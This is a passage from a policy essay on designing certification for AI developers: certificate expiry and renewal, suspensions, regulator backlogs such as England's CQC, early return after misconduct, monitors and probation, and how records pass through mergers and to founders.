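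The certificate belongs to an organisation, as trusted status would, but it does not alone bring lighter oversight from a regulator. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the company to label its products as certified. Together, the auditors must be able to trace signs of serious harm to people to the part of the management system that failed.

A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier first audits the company in two stages. The first stage mainly covers the company's documents and readiness, and the second checks whether it follows its own policies in practice. The certifier then does a smaller surveillance audit at least once a calendar year, the first within 12 months of the decision to certify. In the third year, it audits the whole system again before the certificate expires. At renewal, it also considers complaints and how the system performed over the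 previous three years.

If the certifier has not finished the renewal audit by the expiry date, it may not extend the certificate. It can restore the certificate within six months once the remaining work is complete. After six months, the company must repeat at least the second stage of the original audit. An answer from the IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, allows up to 12 months, apparently for exceptional circumstances.

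A company that renews late gains no extra time. If its certificate expires on 31 March 2027 and the certifier renews it on 31 July, the new certificate runs from 31 July 2027 to 31 March 2030. The certifier may keep the original certification date on the new certificate, but only if the certificate also shows when the last one expired and when the renewal audit took place, so that readers can see the four-month gap.

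The weakness of these rules is that an expired certificate can mean either that the certifier was slow to send its auditors or that the company failed to fix a serious fault in time. A certifier of AI developers should use "lapse" only for the first case and record the second as a failure to meet the requirements.

The word "suspended" is just as ambiguous, because a customer who sees only that word can't tell whether the company had a serious accident or didn't pay its fees. A certifier must suspend a company that seriously or persistently fails the requirements, refuses audits, or asks to be suspended. The *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* from DNV, a large Norwegian certifier, adds unpaid fees, evidence from authorities after a serious accident, and a management system that no longer matches the organisation after an acquisition.

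Suspensions under ISO/IEC 17021-1 should not usually exceed six months. DNV, a certifier, normally gives a company 21 days to appeal. If the company resolves the problem that led to the suspension, the certifier must restore the certificate. Otherwise, it withdraws the certificate or narrows what it covers.

Even a short gap in certification can matter to a business. European Accreditation's *Incorrect References to certification* concerns a company that kept advertising an expired certificate while its renewal was delayed. The company argued that it needed the certification to get business. But its customers were relying on a certificate that was no longer valid, so an AI certifier should insist that a company stop such advertising even if the delay is innocent.

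The certifier must keep a company's records for the current three-year cycle and one more cycle. That may be too short for AI, since a developer could surrender its status and return seven years later, when the certifier no longer had its records. Keeping the records for at least ten years, as California will require of AI auditors, would reduce that risk.

### When the certifier falls behind

England's Care Quality Commission (CQC) shows what can happen if ratings do not expire. The CQC inspects hospitals, family doctors, care homes and home care services, and rates most of them "outstanding", "good", "requires improvement" or "inadequate". It paused routine inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never fully caught up, partly because it introduced new computer systems, a new assessment method and a new staff structure at about the same time. The number of inspections fell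 from 15,757 in 2019 to 6,734 in 2023.

The government asked Penelope Dash to review the regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC). According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024), which supported the review, the average rating was two years old in 2020 and almost four years old by July 2024. The CQC had never rated about 19% of the places it could rate. Dash's *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (2024) mentions one hospital whose rating dated from June 2014.

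Some ratings were older than they looked. The CQC combines five judgements, on matters such as safety and leadership, into one overall rating. Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester had a 2023 overall rating, but three of the five judgements were from 2019. Dash wrote that combining inspections from several years "cannot be credible or right". An AI certifier that combined a new security audit with an old management review would have the same problem, unless it published the date of each.

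The delays also hurt services that had improved. In 2024 a service rated "requires improvement" waited an average of 360 days for another inspection, compared with 142 days in 2015. Some had made every change the CQC asked for and were still waiting. While they waited, councils could refuse them contracts and hospitals could refuse to discharge patients to them.

The backlog has since grown in at least one sector. Social Care Today's *Care ratings are out of sight, but far from out of mind* (2026) reports that 83.5% of community care services had either never been inspected or had a rating more than four years old, up from 60% in 2024. The figure comes from the Homecare Association, a trade body whose members want more inspections, but it is based on the CQC's own data. *Five thousand care homes uninspected for five years, analysis reveals* (Eichler, 2026) reports that 5,429 of England's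 13,475 care homes had gone without a full inspection since February 2021. The CQC tested a new assessment method between June and October 2026. But the NHS Alliance's *CQC inspections are still not fit for purpose* describes a survey in which only 19% of health service leaders thought inspection reports were arriving faster, and some were still waiting after more than a year.

Under the ISO rules, a company can lose its certificate because the certifier was late, while a service rated by the CQC can keep a rating that nobody has checked for a decade. To avoid both problems, an AI certifier could extend a certificate for up to six months if the company applied on time, and mark the entry "renewal overdue; delay by certifier". After six months the status would lapse, with no fault attributed to the company. The company could keep minor benefits during the extension, such as faster appointments,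 but the certifier should not use an audit it has failed to renew as a reason to skip tests of a new model.

A certifier can also estimate in advance how many companies it can handle. Twelve developers on a three-year cycle would need about four full renewals and eight surveillance audits a year, which seems manageable. But Brundage and colleagues also want reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. If each developer had four major releases a year, that would add 48 reviews a year. A certifier staffed only for the 12 scheduled audits would soon be in the same position as the CQC.

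### Should good findings expire sooner than bad ones?

In 2024 the CQC's "outstanding" ratings were on average four years and 11 months old, while its "inadequate" ratings were on average one year old. Inspectors sensibly return first to the places that worry them, but as a result the public had the least recent evidence for the services it was most likely to trust.

Good findings do not necessarily lose value faster than bad ones. Suppose that each year 10% of well-run companies become badly run and 30% of badly run companies become well run. In the long run, 75% of companies will be well run. The table shows the chance that a company is well run now, given what an inspector found in the past.

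| Time since the inspection | Inspector found it well run | Inspector found it badly run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 30% |
| 2 years | 84% | 48% |
| 5 years | 77% | 69% |

Both columns approach 75% at the same rate, and after five years the inspection provides little information. But a trust scheme is meant to identify companies that are better than average. If the certifier wants to be 85% sure that a company is well run, a good finding is enough for less than two years. A bad finding never becomes a reason for trust, because time alone only brings the company back towards the average.

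Good findings should therefore expire sooner, meaning that a company needs new evidence to keep its status. A company with a very old bad finding should be able to apply on roughly the same terms as one with no record. A company that has repaired a fault should have a right to a new inspection within, say, 90 days of asking, rather than having to wait for the finding to fade. Such a right would have helped the English care services that had improved.

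### How a company can earn its status back

Lawyers call the EU procurement test for early return "self-cleaning". Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), the company must prove that it has paid compensation or undertaken to pay it, cooperated and fully explained what happened, and made concrete technical, organisational and staff changes that are suitable for preventing a repeat.

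The public buyer considers these measures in light of how serious the misconduct was, and must give reasons if it finds them insufficient. If the evidence is sufficient, the buyer may not exclude the company on that ground. A company that a court has excluded by final judgment cannot use the procedure while that exclusion lasts.

The company has to prove its case because it knows what it has changed and can produce the documents. The same is true of an AI developer, but a certifier should test the changes itself where it can. For example, a new policy on isolated test environments is weak evidence until someone has tested whether those environments can be escaped.

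Of the three conditions, concrete changes make a repeat less likely and cooperation is some evidence of candour, but compensation mainly helps the victims and reveals little about safety. Compensation should still be a condition of return, but a developer shouldn't get extra credit for paying more. Some victims of AI incidents may be hard to identify or reach, so the developer could set money aside for later claims.

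The main objection to early return is that rich companies can buy it. They can afford the compensation, a well-known law firm and a new compliance department, and may dismiss a junior manager for a decision made higher up. Early return also weakens the deterrent. In the earlier example, a company saved $5 million by skipping a safety check but lost $6 million because it went three years without a status worth $2 million a year. If it can return after one year by spending $1 million on compensation and $1 million on reforms, it loses $4 million in total and comes out $1 million ahead.

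EU officials have considered limiting self-cleaning. Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026) describes a draft regulation, leaked in July, that would have allowed it only for optional grounds of exclusion. The draft also increased the mandatory grounds from six to twelve, so a company convicted of corruption or certain environmental crimes could not have returned early, whatever it changed. The Commission could still alter the draft before formally proposing a regulation in September.

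If the certifier never allows early return, an excluded company has less reason to pay its victims or repair anything until the exclusion is nearly over. A minimum period before return would keep some of the deterrent. In the example, a two-year minimum would raise the company's loss to $6 million, and the company would still have a reason to reform to avoid the third year. For faults without any sign of deliberate misconduct, the certifier could drop the minimum and restore the status once it has confirmed the repair.

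### Monitors and probation

If a certifier is unsure whether the changes will last, it can appoint a monitor, an outside expert who works inside the company for a fixed period and reports to the certifier. Alternatively, it can restore the status on probation, with more frequent audits and a promise to revoke it if the same fault recurs.

A monitor can see whether staff follow the new rules on an ordinary day, and can notice a problem before it causes an incident. But monitors are expensive and usually depend on the company for payment and information. A monitor who hopes for similar work from other companies may be reluctant to seem harsh. The certifier should therefore choose the monitor and set the fee, even if the company pays it.

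Probation is cheaper, but a few releases without an incident are weak evidence of safety, so probation needs active checks, such as having outsiders search the developer's logs. The ISO rules allow certifiers to follow up on suspended companies with unannounced audits, and an AI certifier could use such audits throughout probation.

Boeing's case suggests some caution about relying on a company's own reports. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted deceiving the FAA and accepted three years of conditions, without an independent monitor. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme, a finding Boeing disputed. A monitor might not have prevented any shortcomings, but the government would probably have known about them earlier.

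A monitor makes most sense when an AI developer has concealed something or managed safety badly, because those faults are hard to test for from outside. If the fault was technical, such as an open internet connection, probation with repeated tests should be enough.

### The objection that records protect incumbents

The earlier insurance formula shows how much a scheme based on records could favour established companies. It started every company at the industry average of one incident in two years, or 0.5 a year. If the pass mark were 0.3 a year, a new developer with no incidents would need about 16 months to qualify. But if the certifier measured activity instead of time, a developer with a tenth of the usual activity would need more than 13 years.

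Even if newcomers are free to sell under ordinary oversight, they may struggle to compete if customers insist on certified suppliers, or if a certified competitor can release models months sooner. This disadvantage could also be permanent, because a company that sells less builds its safety record more slowly.

Regulators can make this worse by concentrating on newcomers. The Homecare Association credits the CQC with clearing its backlog of new registrations and setting stricter requirements for new applicants. But most existing community services still had no recent rating, so a newcomer could face a harder test than an established competitor the CQC had not visited for years. An AI certifier should make established developers pass the same tests as newcomers, with their records as additional evidence.

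Records do not always help incumbents. The two developers with known intrusions in 2026 were industry leaders, and a newcomer with no incidents might look safer than either. To avoid favoring the newcomer for its lack of a record, the certifier should treat a missing record as average rather than clean.

Other parts of the EU's procurement reform would help newcomers. According to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*, buyers could no longer require previous public-sector work unless the contract's complexity justified it. They also could not demand a turnover of more than half the contract's value. A certifier could similarly ask for a long record only where no other evidence would be enough.

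Tests can replace history for some purposes. An auditor can check a company's security on its first day, though tests of its models' behaviour are less reliable. Candour is the hardest to test without a history, but the certifier could stage a harmless break-out without warning and time how long the company takes to notice and report it. A company would behave better if it suspected a drill, so the result should count for less than its response to a real incident.

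A newcomer that passes could receive provisional status for 18 months. The benefits should start with the least risky, such as faster appointments and less paperwork, and grow as the newcomer builds a record. The status should end after 18 months unless the certifier confirms it. Otherwise, a newcomer could keep it indefinitely because the certifier was too busy to decide.

### Mergers, new names and founders who leave

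A developer with a bad record could close and reopen under another name, as some American trucking companies have done. The certifier should give each company a permanent number so that a change of name alone doesn't affect its record. If a new company has the same owners and managers as an old one, or uses its models and test systems, it should inherit the old record unless it can show why it should not.

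Mergers can dilute a bad record. Suppose a developer with four incidents in one million hours of agent operation buys another with no incidents in nine million hours. The buyer's rate falls from 4 per million hours to 0.4 on the day of the purchase, although its safety has not changed. The certifier should keep the two records separate until the businesses share managers and safety systems.

The certifier should show some leniency in the opposite case, when a careful developer buys a troubled one. If the buyer immediately loses its own status, careful developers won't want to buy troubled companies and repair them. The buyer could keep its status for its existing business while the certifier inspects the new part. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already requires certified companies to report changes in ownership and key staff without delay, and a large change may lead to a new audit of the whole system.

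A record can also follow people. Under the EU directive, buyers must exclude a company if someone on its board, or with power to represent or control it, has a final conviction for certain serious crimes. This prevents a convicted executive from avoiding exclusion by starting a new company. But few AI incidents will lead to convictions, so a certifier that copied this rule would almost never use it. The certifier could instead rely on a finding that a senior person hid an incident or ignored a clear warning, provided that person had a chance to contest the finding.

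The certifier should not transfer a company's whole record to everyone who worked there. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it would make no sense to hold them responsible for what OpenAI's agents did five years later. Ordinary engineers should be exempt altogether. Otherwise developers would hesitate to hire people who had worked at a company during an incident, including those who reported it and those who know best how to prevent the next one.

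The certifier should be even more cautious about transferring good records. A founder who ran an excellent safety team elsewhere brings useful knowledge, and the certifier could count that in an application for provisional status. But the founder's old company also had trained staff, working controls and years of practice, which the new company still has to build.
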